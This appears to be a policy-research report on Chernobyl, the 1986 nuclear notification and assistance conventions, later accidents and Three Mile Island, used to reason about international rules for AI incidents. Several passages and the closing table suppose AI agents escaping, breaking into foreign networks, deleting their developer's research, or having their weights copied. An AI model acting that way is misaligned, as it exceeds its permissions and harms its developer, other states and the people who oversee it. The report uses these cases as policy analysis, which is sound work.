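He presented Chernobyl as one of several accidents at Soviet, American, British and other plants, and as a warning to every country with reactors. A state where an accident happens has an obvious interest in presenting the danger as shared, since this spreads the blame, but that does not make the claim false. More than 370 reactors were operating worldwide, and a notification rule would apply to all of them.

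The White House replied on the same day (Reagan Library, 1986). Like Gorbachev's speech, the reply combined blame with support for cooperation, and neither side waited for an apology before taking up the other's proposal. The administration thought Gorbachev's safety proposals deserved "the most serious consideration" and strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents. It also called his charges unfounded and said extreme Soviet secrecy had made inaccurate press reports inevitable.

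American officials were calculating as well as indignant. The White House denied trying to make political capital out of the tragedy, but Jack Matlock, who advised on Soviet affairs at the National Security Council, had considered how far to exploit it. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his memo, he called the Soviet handling of the accident a "PR fiasco" and thought the United States could benefit from it indirectly. He warned against exploiting it too much, because that could alienate European publics and corner Gorbachev before further negotiations. Such restraint may have mattered a good deal, though it is hard to see in public statements.

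On 15 May the American embassy in Moscow cabled its assessment, now in the Reagan Library's *Gorbachev Speeches* (1986). The diplomats saw an opening in the proposal to strengthen the IAEA, which they noted might reverse Moscow's insistence on holding down the agency's budget. In the same cable, they called a Soviet assurance that tourists could safely visit Kiev "disingenuous at best".

Gorbachev soon enlarged his proposals in a letter to Blix, *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (Gorbachev, 1986). He suggested putting notification and assistance into one or more special conventions, and was willing to start with a provisional notification system as early as June, as several other states had proposed. He also asked for safety recommendations with national and, where appropriate, international checks on compliance, joint development of safer reactors, common limits for radiation exposure, measures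 against nuclear terrorism, and agreement on how to treat material and psychological damage from accidents. Finally, he wanted to prevent attempts to use accidents to raise tension between states, which was presumably a complaint about the previous month.

### What Moscow told Vienna

The G7 had asked the Soviet Union to take part in an analysis of the accident. This was a harder test than talking about a treaty because an honest account would expose the reactor design, which the Soviet Union still depended on.

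Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, explained the accident to the Politburo on 3 July, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). The operators had been testing whether a slowing turbine could power the station until its emergency generators started. They had switched off the emergency cooling, kept too few control rods in the core and let the power fall far below the level the test required. Shcherbina considered these mistakes the key cause, but the reactor's design had turned them into the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. When cooling water in this type of reactor turned to steam, the reaction sped up about twice as strongly as the designers had projected. The control rods meant to stop the reactor could make this worse in the first moments after entering the core. Experts had told the inquiry that international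 inspectors would "ostracize" the reactor.

The meeting then turned into a quarrel between ministries. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, Chernyaev (1986), an aide to Gorbachev, recorded the energy minister, Anatoly Majorets, saying that foreign specialists had evidently modelled the accident already and asking whether the Soviet Union should now lie to the IAEA. Gorbachev wanted to inform the agency and the world honestly. "Openness would be a great victory for us," he said, adding that the West knew the facts anyway. Dobrynin had made much the same point in April.

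The public heard a simpler account on 19 July. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Atom Disaster on Negligence* (1986) reported that the Politburo had blamed gross negligence, dismissed four officials and promised trials. This was the Soviet equivalent of attributing an AI escape to developer failure, because it blamed the people who ran the plant and those directly above them.

The experts met in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (Gittus, 1986), a British delegate's notes, recounts that so many people attended that the organisers needed a second room with a television link. The Soviet delegation, under the chemist Valery Legasov, gave a long, detailed account that impressed many listeners. The delegation admitted weaknesses in the design but put the main blame on the operators, although Legasov had told the Politburo in July that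 the reactor failed most of the important safety requirements. The IAEA's own advisers also emphasised the operators' role at first, and gave more weight to the design only in 1992.

The meeting in Vienna thus heard only part of the truth, though far more than anyone had expected in May. This account came too late to explain why states wanted a treaty. When Blix opened the meeting, schemes for notification and emergency assistance already existed, and he expected states to adopt them formally in September. One of the five conditions for an international agreement is clear evidence about what caused the harm. In this case, governments could negotiate a duty to report accidents before they understood this one, because they only needed to know where the radiation had come from and that nobody had warned them.

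### Why agreement came within five months

Chernobyl's fallout landed on many countries, which gave them a legitimate complaint, and no government could treat the accident as a purely Soviet affair. Reagan made this point in his radio address. The fallout explains the demand for a rule, but not why the Soviet government, which was the most exposed to criticism, agreed to one so fast.

Having an agency already in place clearly helped. The Option Space, the newsletter that proposed the five conditions, argues that without the IAEA governments would probably have needed years to reach agreement. Western states might have seen a conference convened by the Soviets as a trap, and the Soviets might have seen a Western one the same way. Permanent members could veto action in the Security Council, and the OECD, the club of rich market economies, did not include the Soviet Union. The IAEA had nuclear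 experts, lawyers who could draft a treaty, earlier guidelines to build on and members from both blocs. But it had nearly all of this in 1979 too, when Three Mile Island led to no treaty, so an agency was not enough on its own.

The narrow scope of the request probably mattered at least as much. A duty to report accidents does not require states to close reactors or admit foreign inspectors. The G7 asked for such a duty on 5 May and Gorbachev proposed one on 14 May, before any real negotiation had taken place. The two conventions that states signed in September left out the more demanding parts of his letter to Blix, such as checks on compliance and shared reactor development. Agreement within five months was quick but not extraordinary, because the rule demanded little of states and both sides had already asked for it.

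Both blocs also wanted to rescue nuclear power, a motive that the usual explanations tend to leave out. Gorbachev told Soviet viewers that it was hard to imagine the future of the world economy without it, and the G7 leaders had similarly predicted its wider use. At the Politburo in July he called the Chernobyl-type reactors dangerous, but when an official suggested shutting down some of the country's reactors, he dismissed the idea as not serious. A notification system let each government show frightened citizens that it had acted while its reactors kept running. The Japanese plan of 1 May is the best evidence for this, because it puts the two aims side by side and no outsider was expected to read it.

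Moscow also wanted to repair its standing. In the July meeting Gorbachev said that the accident had done great political damage and discredited Soviet science and technology. Western diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that his silence had damaged his credibility in Western Europe (*Nuclear Plant Crisis Is Over, Soviets Report*). Blame may therefore have pushed the Soviet Union towards the treaty. A state accused of hiding an accident can answer the charge fairly easily by promising not to hide another. This works only if the accusers leave it a way to regain their trust, as Matlock wanted to do and as the G7 did when it welcomed the talks with Blix.

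Glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, seems to me the weakest explanation, at least for the conventions. He had begun to promote it before the accident, and it did not prevent the silence. Even his speech of 14 May was selective. He said that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness, but two days earlier a secret protocol of the Politburo's working group had recorded 345 people with symptoms and 10,198 in hospital for examination or treatment. On 8 May the health ministry had raised the permissible exposure for the population tenfold. In her essay in the National Security Archive collection, the journalist and deputy Alla Yaroshinskaya, who copied these protocols in 1991, linked the new limits to a sudden wave of hospital discharges. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that she had accused the leadership of inventing separate truths for the East, the West and the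 IAEA.

Yaroshinskaya's documents are hard to reconcile with the idea that a newly honest government chose to tell the world everything. They should be read with some caution, because she was a campaigner with good reason to be angry, and Soviet doctors may have used "symptoms" and "sickness" to mean slightly different things. Glasnost does help to explain the detail of the Vienna report and the unusual frankness of the July quarrel. Chernobyl also influenced glasnost. According to Savranskaya, Gorbachev wrote about twenty years later that the disaster had done more than anything else to open the way to freer expression.

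It also helped that the disaster was clearly an accident. Filipp Bobkov of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the Politburo in July that sabotage was ruled out. No Western government had reason to think that Moscow had contaminated Sweden on purpose, because the Soviet Union itself was hit worst. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign ministry may do no harm in its home country, and the ministry's officials would then lack this evidence that the break-in was unintended.

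We can't rank these explanations from one case in which all of them were present. But the documents show what officials were trying to achieve, and they suggest that how little the rule required of states and the shared interest in nuclear power mattered more than any change in attitude.

### Did Chernobyl help nuclear arms control?

People sometimes also credit the accident with frightening Gorbachev, and perhaps Reagan, into disarmament. The timing makes this look plausible. The two leaders came close to agreeing on radical cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles.

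Gorbachev linked the accident to nuclear weapons in his May speech, saying that existing arsenals contained thousands of catastrophes worse than Chernobyl. He extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to meet Reagan at once to agree on a test ban. Diplomats suspected a stunt. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* quoted one who called it "a rather naked attempt to take propaganda advantage" of the accident.

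He said similar things in private, which is better evidence because he had no foreign audience to impress. Chernyaev's notes from a Politburo session before July record him saying that one or two more accidents like this would be worse than a total nuclear war, which is an exaggeration. In July both he and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, compared the explosion to a weapon of mass destruction.

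Gorbachev's policy on nuclear weapons predated the April accident, so the accident could hardly have caused it. He had published a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons in January, and the test moratorium had lasted for most of a year by the time he wrote to Blix. The accident also failed to change Washington's position on testing, the issue to which he tied it most closely. In its reply of 14 May, the White House said it saw no point in a summit confined to testing and restated its existing proposal to halve strategic weapons. The United States never joined the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

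More modestly, Chernobyl may have made Gorbachev more willing to make concessions, by showing him what contamination on that scale meant and how badly his military and nuclear ministries had informed him. But the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Reagan left Tokyo confident that Gorbachev badly wanted a summit to repair his image, which could as easily have encouraged Washington to wait for a better offer. Historians can document what Gorbachev said about the accident, to whom and when, but they can't show what he would have offered at Reykjavik without it, because he was already under pressure from a weak economy and the cost of the arms race, and had wanted deep arms cuts before the accident.

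## Early notification and assistance: the 1986 conventions

The Chernobyl accident prompted two conventions, both dated 26 September 1986, that have outlasted the Soviet Union. The notification convention has 136 parties, including Russia, Ukraine, the United States, China and Japan, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI incidents would probably start from these texts, so it matters what they require and what governments did when later accidents tested them.

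### The duty to notify

The first two articles of the notification convention contain its core duty. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control, so a government can't stay silent on the ground that a private firm runs the plant. The duty applies only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and the release has crossed or could cross a border in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

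When the early notification convention applies, the originating state must "forthwith" report what happened, when and where to the IAEA and to every state that the release may physically affect. It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA, which passes the message on. The convention sets no deadline in hours.

The state must then promptly send more detailed data, including the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective measures taken. It only has to send what it has at the time and can add to it later, so an unfinished investigation does not excuse it from reporting. Each party must also keep a contact point that foreign officials can reach at any hour.

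The convention does not define "significance", however, and sets no radiation dose or quantity of material above which a state must report. The originating state is the first to judge whether an accident is significant, when it knows little and has good reason to hope that it is not.

The early notification convention gives little help to a state that detects radiation without having been warned. Article 6 requires a party to answer questions from affected states only if it is already providing information under Article 2. If the convention had been in force in April 1986, Sweden could have accused Moscow of breaching the duty to notify, but Article 6 would not have required the Soviet official who claimed to have no information to answer the Swedish embassy's question.

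The convention's duty to notify also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including those on submarines, along with fuel and waste sites, transport, and various civilian uses of radioactive isotopes. For any other accident, Article 3 says only that states "may" notify. In 1986 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would do so after accidents with nuclear weapons, but this was a political promise that the convention does not oblige them to keep.

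### Asking for help

The assistance convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets any party ask for help in a nuclear or radiological emergency, even if the accident happened outside its territory. The requesting state describes what it needs, and each state it asks must promptly reply whether it can help and on what terms, though it may refuse. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send, within the limits of their capabilities.

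Most of the remaining articles deal with worries that might keep a government from asking for help, or another from sending it:

- The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory. The helpers' own team leader keeps immediate charge of their staff and equipment.
- Helpers may work for free or ask for their costs back. In deciding, they must consider where the accident originated and the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities.
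- The requesting state can't arrest or prosecute foreign staff for what they do as part of their duties, or seize their equipment.
- Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the assistance.

Article 10 of the assistance convention, "Claims and compensation", covers damage done while providing help. Except in cases of wilful misconduct, the requesting state may not sue its helpers, must handle claims that others bring against them, and must compensate them for staff who are killed or injured. States can opt out of much of this, and of most of the immunities, when they join. Neither convention entitles victims of the accident itself to compensation.

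### A text prepared in advance

Negotiators in the summer of 1986 already had models for these rules in two sets of guidelines that the IAEA had published shortly before Chernobyl. The *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) came from a process that the IAEA's Board of Governors had started in February 1982. They provided that the requesting state should direct the work, protect helpers from liability and admit their equipment duty-free. Using the guidelines did not oblige any state to request, accept, offer or provide assistance.

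The second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), did the same for notification. Experts and observers from 19 states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, took part in the meetings in May 1984. They proposed that states report an actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The 1986 notification convention uses almost the same words, and most of the data it lists also appear in the guidelines. Soviet and American experts had therefore discussed the treaty's central idea about two years before the Chernobyl accident.

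The negotiators did depart from the 1985 guidelines in some ways. The guidelines were meant for neighbouring states that chose to make an arrangement with each other, and would have been of little use to Sweden, hundreds of miles from the reactor. They also advised that a neighbouring state should not normally protect its people earlier, or more strictly, than the state where the accident happened. The convention omits this advice, which would have been hard to defend after Chernobyl because it would have tied Swedish precautions to Soviet ones. The guidelines also recommended that states keep the exchanged information confidential. The convention lets recipients use it freely unless the notifying state provides it in confidence.

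The guidelines also recommended joint emergency plans, regular exercises and compatible protective measures on both sides of a border, none of which the notification convention requires. All of these take work even in years without an emergency.

Having a draft helped, as did the low threshold for entry into force. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the notification convention needed the consent of only three states, received it on the day of its adoption, and took effect on 27 October 1986. The assistance convention took effect on 26 February 1987.

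### What the conventions leave out

Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors, allows inspectors to check whether a state has reported an accident, or penalizes a state for failing to report one. If two parties disagree about what the notification convention requires, they must first negotiate. After a year, either can take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can exempt itself from both. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* shows that Algeria did so. Uzbekistan made a declaration under the same clause in 2025, according to Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

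States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in the 1990s. Its preamble, in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. Parties must have emergency plans and test them routinely. If an accident could affect neighbouring states, parties must give those states the information they need for their own planning. Parties report on these measures at regular review meetings, where other parties can question them. This is more than the 1986 conventions require, but it still relies on what each government reports about itself.

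Compensation after Chernobyl came almost entirely from the victims' own governments. Several Western governments raised the question of Soviet liability, and some reserved the right to claim compensation, but none formally did. West Germany paid its farmers for lost produce, and Britain paid for restrictions on sheep from some upland farms, which lasted until 2012. The Soviet Union denied that it owed anything and argued that much of the loss came from unnecessary precautions.

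This argument was self-serving, but it pointed to a real difficulty. Governments had set different limits for contaminated food, so a court would have had to decide how much of the loss was due to the reactor and how much to a ministry's caution. The Soviet Union had also joined neither of the main treaties on nuclear liability. States with their own reactors may have been wary of a precedent that could cost them a great deal.

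Canada had done better after a smaller accident. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over its territory in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981 without admitting liability. Both states had already joined a treaty that made the launching state liable for damage on the ground. The case suggests that rules on compensation have to exist before an accident, because afterwards the government that would have to pay has little reason to accept them. It is only one settlement, though, and the sum was tiny compared with the losses from Chernobyl.

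### Fukushima: a state that reported

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan and led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The IAEA's own seismic centre alerted the officer on duty within an hour of the earthquake, and 39 minutes later the agency contacted Japan's nuclear regulator without waiting for Japan to call.

The first formal message from Japan's nuclear regulator reached the IAEA in Vienna three hours after the 2011 earthquake. It mentioned only Onagawa, another plant on the same coast, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. The second message, an hour later, mentioned Fukushima Daiichi. These delays look modest for a country in the middle of a natural disaster, and the Soviet Union had taken two days to say anything about Chernobyl. Japan went on to send more than 950 messages.

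The system had problems that these numbers don't show. The agency's early information came mostly from the prime minister's press releases, which it had to get translated from Japanese. The headquarters that managed Japan's response was not an official contact point under the conventions, so the agency did not at first receive information that the headquarters was already giving to the public. Many governments failed to acknowledge the first alert, so IAEA staff had to telephone them.

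Japan supplied all this information under Article 3, the voluntary clause, and did not invoke the assistance convention either, according to a footnote in *IAEA Activities in Response to the Fukushima Accident* (IAEA, 2011). Japan presumably judged that the release would not be significant for the safety of any other state. Most of the fallout went over the Pacific, and the doses abroad were small. Even so, the convention was written in response to Chernobyl, and Japan's reporting of the worst nuclear accident since then was legally voluntary.

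Japan also got help without using the assistance convention. On 15 March it asked the IAEA for experts on environmental monitoring and the health effects of radiation, and the next day the agency forwarded the United States and France a Japanese request for robots and remotely controlled vehicles. The agency runs its emergency system whether or not a state invokes either treaty. According to *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*, a team that had visited Japan for the IAEA still criticised Tokyo in June for never implementing the convention on nuclear emergencies.

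The more serious failure came before the accident, in emergency planning, where the 1986 conventions place no obligations on states. Japan had tried in 2006 to align its planning with the IAEA's voluntary standards, but the IAEA found that the effort collapsed because national authorities disagreed. One reason for not changing the rules was that people living near the plants had been persuaded that a major accident would not happen, and officials would have struggled to explain why they were now planning for one. Japanese diplomats had shown a similar reluctance at the 1986 Tokyo summit.

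Fukushima is a poor test of whether the duty to notify can overcome secrecy, because Japan couldn't have hidden the accident. People around the world knew about the earthquake within minutes, and television soon showed the reactor buildings exploding. Japan could still have released less information than it did.

### Ruthenium: an accident nobody admits

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal found in spent nuclear fuel, but no government had reported an accident. The amounts were far too small to harm anyone in Europe. The IAEA asked its members to share measurements and report any event that might explain them, but none admitted to one.

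France's radiation protection institute concluded from wind patterns that the release had most likely come from between the Volga and the Urals. The suspected source was Mayak, a complex in the southern Urals that reprocesses spent fuel. The institute estimated that a release of this size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the source.

Rosatom, the Russian state company that runs Mayak, denied there had been an accident. In November, Russia's weather service reported that ruthenium near Mayak had reached almost 1,000 times the previous month's level in late September, though it said this was still within permitted limits. A commission set up by Rosatom cleared the plant and suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere. In 2019, dozens of scientists who had pooled measurements from across Europe concluded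 that Mayak was the most likely source, but Russia has never accepted this.

Even if the scientists are right, Russia may not have broken the convention, because the duty to report depends on a release's "significance" for safety in other countries. The ruthenium crossed many borders but didn't matter for safety in any country it reached, so Russia could admit the release and still deny that it had to report it. However, the duty also covers releases that only might turn out to be significant abroad, and operators can't know in the first hours how far a cloud will travel. No state is known to have taken the dispute to arbitration or to court. Governments had little to gain from doing so, since none of their citizens had been injured and Russia hadn't admitted the release.

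### Nyonoksa: a military secret

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. Russia's defence ministry said at first that nothing harmful had escaped. Officials in Severodvinsk, a nearby city, posted a notice on their website reporting a brief rise in radiation, then removed it. The weather service later confirmed that radiation in the city had reached 4 to 16 times its normal level.

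Rosatom said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for a liquid-fuelled engine. American officials thought Russia had been developing a cruise missile powered by a small reactor. In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering such a missile from the sea.

The difference between the two accounts matters because the convention's list covers a reactor "wherever located". An isotope source in a weapon is much harder to fit in, since the list includes isotopes for civilian purposes and for power in space. Rosatom's version therefore puts the accident close to those for which Article 3 makes notification voluntary, though that version may also be true. No notification from Russia under either article has become public. As in 2017, Russia could also argue that no foreign country was in danger.

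In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data abroad. When asked about this, a Russian deputy foreign minister pointed out that sending the data was voluntary. A technical fault is possible but is not the most natural explanation for several stations failing at once. Whatever the cause, foreign governments lost some of the measurements they could have used to check the Russian account.

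### When a state prefers silence

Japan used the voluntary article, and Russia is not publicly known to have used either article. There seems to be no well-documented case since 1986 in which a state formally notified others under Article 2, partly because few accidents have been large enough to require it. States have used the assistance convention more. A government in need benefits from asking for help, whereas a warning mostly benefits other people. Brazil requested help under the convention in 1987, after scavengers in Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, which killed four people.

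I think the notification duty is useful even if honest states would report anyway and dishonest ones would ignore it, because states keep silent for different reasons, including neglect. In April 1986 the Soviet leaders seem to have overlooked their neighbours rather than decided to deceive them. A treaty can help with such neglect by giving some official the job of sending the message, a form to fill in, and a good answer to a superior who would rather wait until more is known. Even a few hours' earlier warning can matter to people who should keep their children indoors or avoid fresh milk.

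The duty to notify can do much less when a government has decided to hide an accident. In 2017 Russia's critics had monitoring stations all over Europe, and their measurements did far more than the convention to establish what had happened. The convention gave them a standard to appeal to, but its threshold for notification was vague enough for Russia to dispute that it had been crossed. A clearer threshold would help, and so would a right for any state that detects radiation to demand an answer. Both would still depend on someone outside the country being able to detect the accident, which is easier with a radioactive cloud than with most other dangers.

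The record may also make the convention look worse than it is. A government that promptly tells its neighbours about a small leak attracts little attention, while a failed cover-up becomes famous. The record also omits any cover-up that succeeded. No later accident has repeated the conditions of Chernobyl, where a secretive government had a release too large to hide. Such a government would now have a legal duty to notify other countries and a number to call, and would know that they would discover the release within a day or two. It would probably report sooner than Moscow did in 1986, though perhaps more from fear of discovery than because of the treaty.

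## Three Mile Island and harm that stays at home

The 1986 notification convention applies only when a release crosses or might cross a border. On 28 March 1979, seven years before Chernobyl, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and nearly all of its radioactive material stayed inside the plant. Foreign governments followed the accident closely, and several made domestic changes, but they signed no treaty in response.

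### A stuck valve

At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut itself down, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve then stuck open instead of closing, and cooling water escaped through it as steam. Instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was shut, and no gauge measured the water level over the core. The operators thought the system was getting too full, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. This account comes from the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) reports that about half of the core had melted by the time engineers found and closed the valve.

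Very little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the two million or so people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray. Nobody at the edge of the site could have received more than about a year's worth of natural background radiation. Later studies found negligible effects on health.

People were frightened anyway. Officials contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. On 30 March the governor told pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, according to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, and about 140,000 people left the area. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Americans went from about 60% in favor of building nuclear plants and 30% opposed to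 a roughly even split immediately after the accident.

### What other governments did

Many governments wanted firsthand information. The National Archives' *International Aspects of the Three Mile Island Incident II* describes cables in which American embassies reported that the Dutch sent observers and that West Germany offered technical help and sent two reactor safety experts. The embassy in Tokyo called the Japanese reaction "intense" but found officials calmer than the press.

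The Swedish Embassy (1979) told the NRC that Swedish inspectors were due in Washington for talks on 18 April. A French team led by an adviser to the industry minister came for a week and wrote a 55-page report. Shea (1979), who ran the NRC's international office, lists delegations from 17 governments and three international organisations in *Reports Generated and Actions Initiated by Other Countries*. His list includes Denmark, which had no nuclear power plants, but no Communist governments.

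These visits are fairly good evidence of the shared-danger reading, since governments had little other reason to study an American valve. The French government also ordered new safety checks on 11 working plants and 14 under construction or authorised, according to *N-plant area ‘now safe’*, a newspaper report of 11 April 1979. But Prime Minister Raymond Barre told the public that France had no choice but nuclear energy, because the alternative was recession and mass unemployment. According to the same report, a West German official proposed a reactor safety conference for the non-Communist industrial nations, a call for international action that left out the Soviet Union.

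The French public seems to have agreed with Barre. Only 13% of those polled thought France was immune to such an accident, and 76% considered the American one serious or worse, yet opposition to nuclear power fell slightly, if it changed at all. Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World* compares this with large rises in opposition in Canada and Sweden and very little change in Japan and West Germany. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different wording and intervals, but it suggests that people can believe a disaster could happen in their own country and still support the technology.

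When the accident affected policy in other countries, it usually helped a campaign that already existed. More than 50,000 people demonstrated against a planned nuclear waste and reprocessing site at Gorleben, in northern Germany. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* calls the effect on the state's prime minister decisive. But according to the Australian magazine Inside Story, farmers had planned the rally for 31 March before the accident and had hoped for a little over 10,000 people.

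In Sweden, where nuclear power was already contentious, the government called a referendum that led to a decision to phase it out by 2010. Csereklyei cites the political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, who concluded that there would have been no referendum without the accident, but that the parties were mainly pursuing short-term political interests. At the end of 2010, about two-thirds of the Swedish plants were still running.

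### What spread without a treaty

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, whose report led to major reforms at the NRC. The regulator tightened its rules on operator training, control room design and emergency planning, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant, and required operators to report significant events immediately. The United States therefore had a domestic early notification rule well before any general treaty required it to warn Canada of an accident.

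In December 1979 American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund themselves. It writes standards, inspects plants and compares their performance, so managers know how they rank among their peers. The companies had a selfish reason to accept this, because one operator's accident had damaged all their reputations.

The IAEA reviewed its safety codes, which remained voluntary. In 1982 it launched a programme of review missions, in which foreign experts examine a plant at the host government's invitation. The accident may also have influenced the guidelines from those years that negotiators used as models in 1986.

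After Chernobyl, operators from many countries founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which borrowed INPO's methods of peer review and shared performance data. The American reform spread abroad only after this second accident had made operators everywhere want it. A domestic accident can evidently contribute to international safety, but slowly, and nobody in 1979 could have counted on a second accident to spread the reform.

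### Did reactor construction fall by 72 percent?

Some claims about the accident's effect abroad are much larger. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, states that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. It warns that an AI disaster could stall American innovation in the same way. The full version, in the online journal Just Security, attributes the figure only to "statistical analysis".

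The analysis may be Fuhrmann (2012), *Splitting Atoms*, which covers reactor construction in 129 countries from 1965 to 2000. It found that major accidents substantially reduced the probability that a country would build a reactor. If the 72 percent comes from a similar model, it describes a change in that probability, and the number of reactors under construction may have fallen by less. According to Busby (2013), *Vaunted Hopes*, that number fell 48 percent, from 233 in 1979 to 120 in 1987, a period that includes the first months after Chernobyl.

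The accident also seems unlikely to have caused most of the decline. Csereklyei studied 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, accounting for their energy use, and found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. Construction starts had already fallen sharply from 1977. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for large power stations weakened, and high interest rates made them more expensive to finance. Hultman and Koomey (2013) report in *Three Mile Island* that 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

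These causes are hard to separate statistically. If a model only compares the years before and after the accident, 1979 is the dividing line for every country. The estimated effect of the accident will then include anything else that changed around that time and that the model leaves out, such as the cost of borrowing. It would be more informative to compare countries that had more reason to worry about the accident with countries that had less.

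The two studies may also disagree because they cover different countries. Fuhrmann found that accidents had the strongest effect in democracies and in states that had not yet invested in nuclear energy. A sample of 31 countries, presumably most of them with reactors, would miss many of the states that decided never to build any. So Three Mile Island may have discouraged some newcomers without much effect on countries that were already building reactors. Csereklyei does expect an accident to have a long-lasting effect in the country where it happens, and no new reactor construction began in the United States for about 30 years afterward.

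Even if the 72 percent figure is correct, it is weak evidence about international cooperation, because countries can each stop building reactors without agreeing on anything.

### Did Chernobyl lead to treaties because the harm crossed borders?

Chernobyl led to treaties because its fallout landed on other countries, whereas Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad and led to none. This suggests that an AI incident, which may do all its damage in the country where it starts, would produce fewer international agreements than Chernobyl did.

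The comparison gives the first step some support, because both accidents involved the same technology and the same international agency. But Chernobyl was also far more severe, the Soviet government hid it for two days, and by 1986 negotiators had draft rules that had not existed in 1979. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered.

Fukushima gives the argument limited support. It has the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but most of the fallout went over the Pacific, and governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan. Severity alone is therefore not enough to produce a treaty. However, the notification and assistance conventions already existed in 2011, and Japan had not hidden the accident, so there was less for a new treaty to fix.

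Governments can also take drastic action without having suffered any harm. Within days of the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended her plan to extend the lives of Germany's 17 reactors and ordered the seven oldest to shut down for at least three months, as Power Magazine's *International Reactions to Japanese Nuclear Crisis* reported. Switzerland took similar measures. German voters evidently saw a risk in their own reactors, even though Germany was very unlikely to have an earthquake and tsunami like those that wrecked the Japanese plant.

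Governments can also reach international agreements without first suffering serious harm. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 ended without a nuclear attack, and the next year Washington and Moscow set up a hotline. The American and Chinese alert system of September 2026 followed incidents that had done little lasting damage. In both cases, each government could imagine being badly hurt next time.

Cross-border harm gives another government grounds to complain. After Chernobyl, Sweden could ask why nobody had warned it, and a duty to notify was the natural response. After Three Mile Island, no foreign government had a similar complaint, and each could retrain its operators and check its valves without anyone else's consent. The first step of the argument is therefore plausible for rules on notification and compensation, but much weaker for safety standards, on which even Chernobyl produced no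 treaty until the 1990s.

### Which AI harms stay at home?

The second step treats all AI incidents as alike. Whether the damage stays in the state where it began depends on what went wrong, and a foreign government may be in danger even if nobody in its country has been hurt yet.

| What goes wrong | Are people abroad hurt? | Can other states tell? | Do they run the same risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
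| An agent damages its own developer's systems | Not directly | Only if the company tells them or its service fails | Yes, if their companies use similar agents |
| An agent enters foreign networks | Yes | Sometimes, but often not whose agent it was | As victims, yes; as the source, only if someone runs such agents there |
| A model with a dangerous fault is in use abroad | Not yet, or only in some places | Partly, by testing the model | Yes, until the developer fixes or withdraws it |
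| Someone copies a model's weights | Not at first | Rarely | Yes, since the copy can run anywhere |
| All developers' models share a weakness | Perhaps not | Yes, by testing their own models | Yes, if they build or use such models |

Damage inside one company is the closest match to Three Mile Island. If an agent deleted a year of its developer's research, a foreign government would have no grounds for complaint and might never hear of it. If it did hear, it would want to know whether an agent at one of its own companies could do the same.

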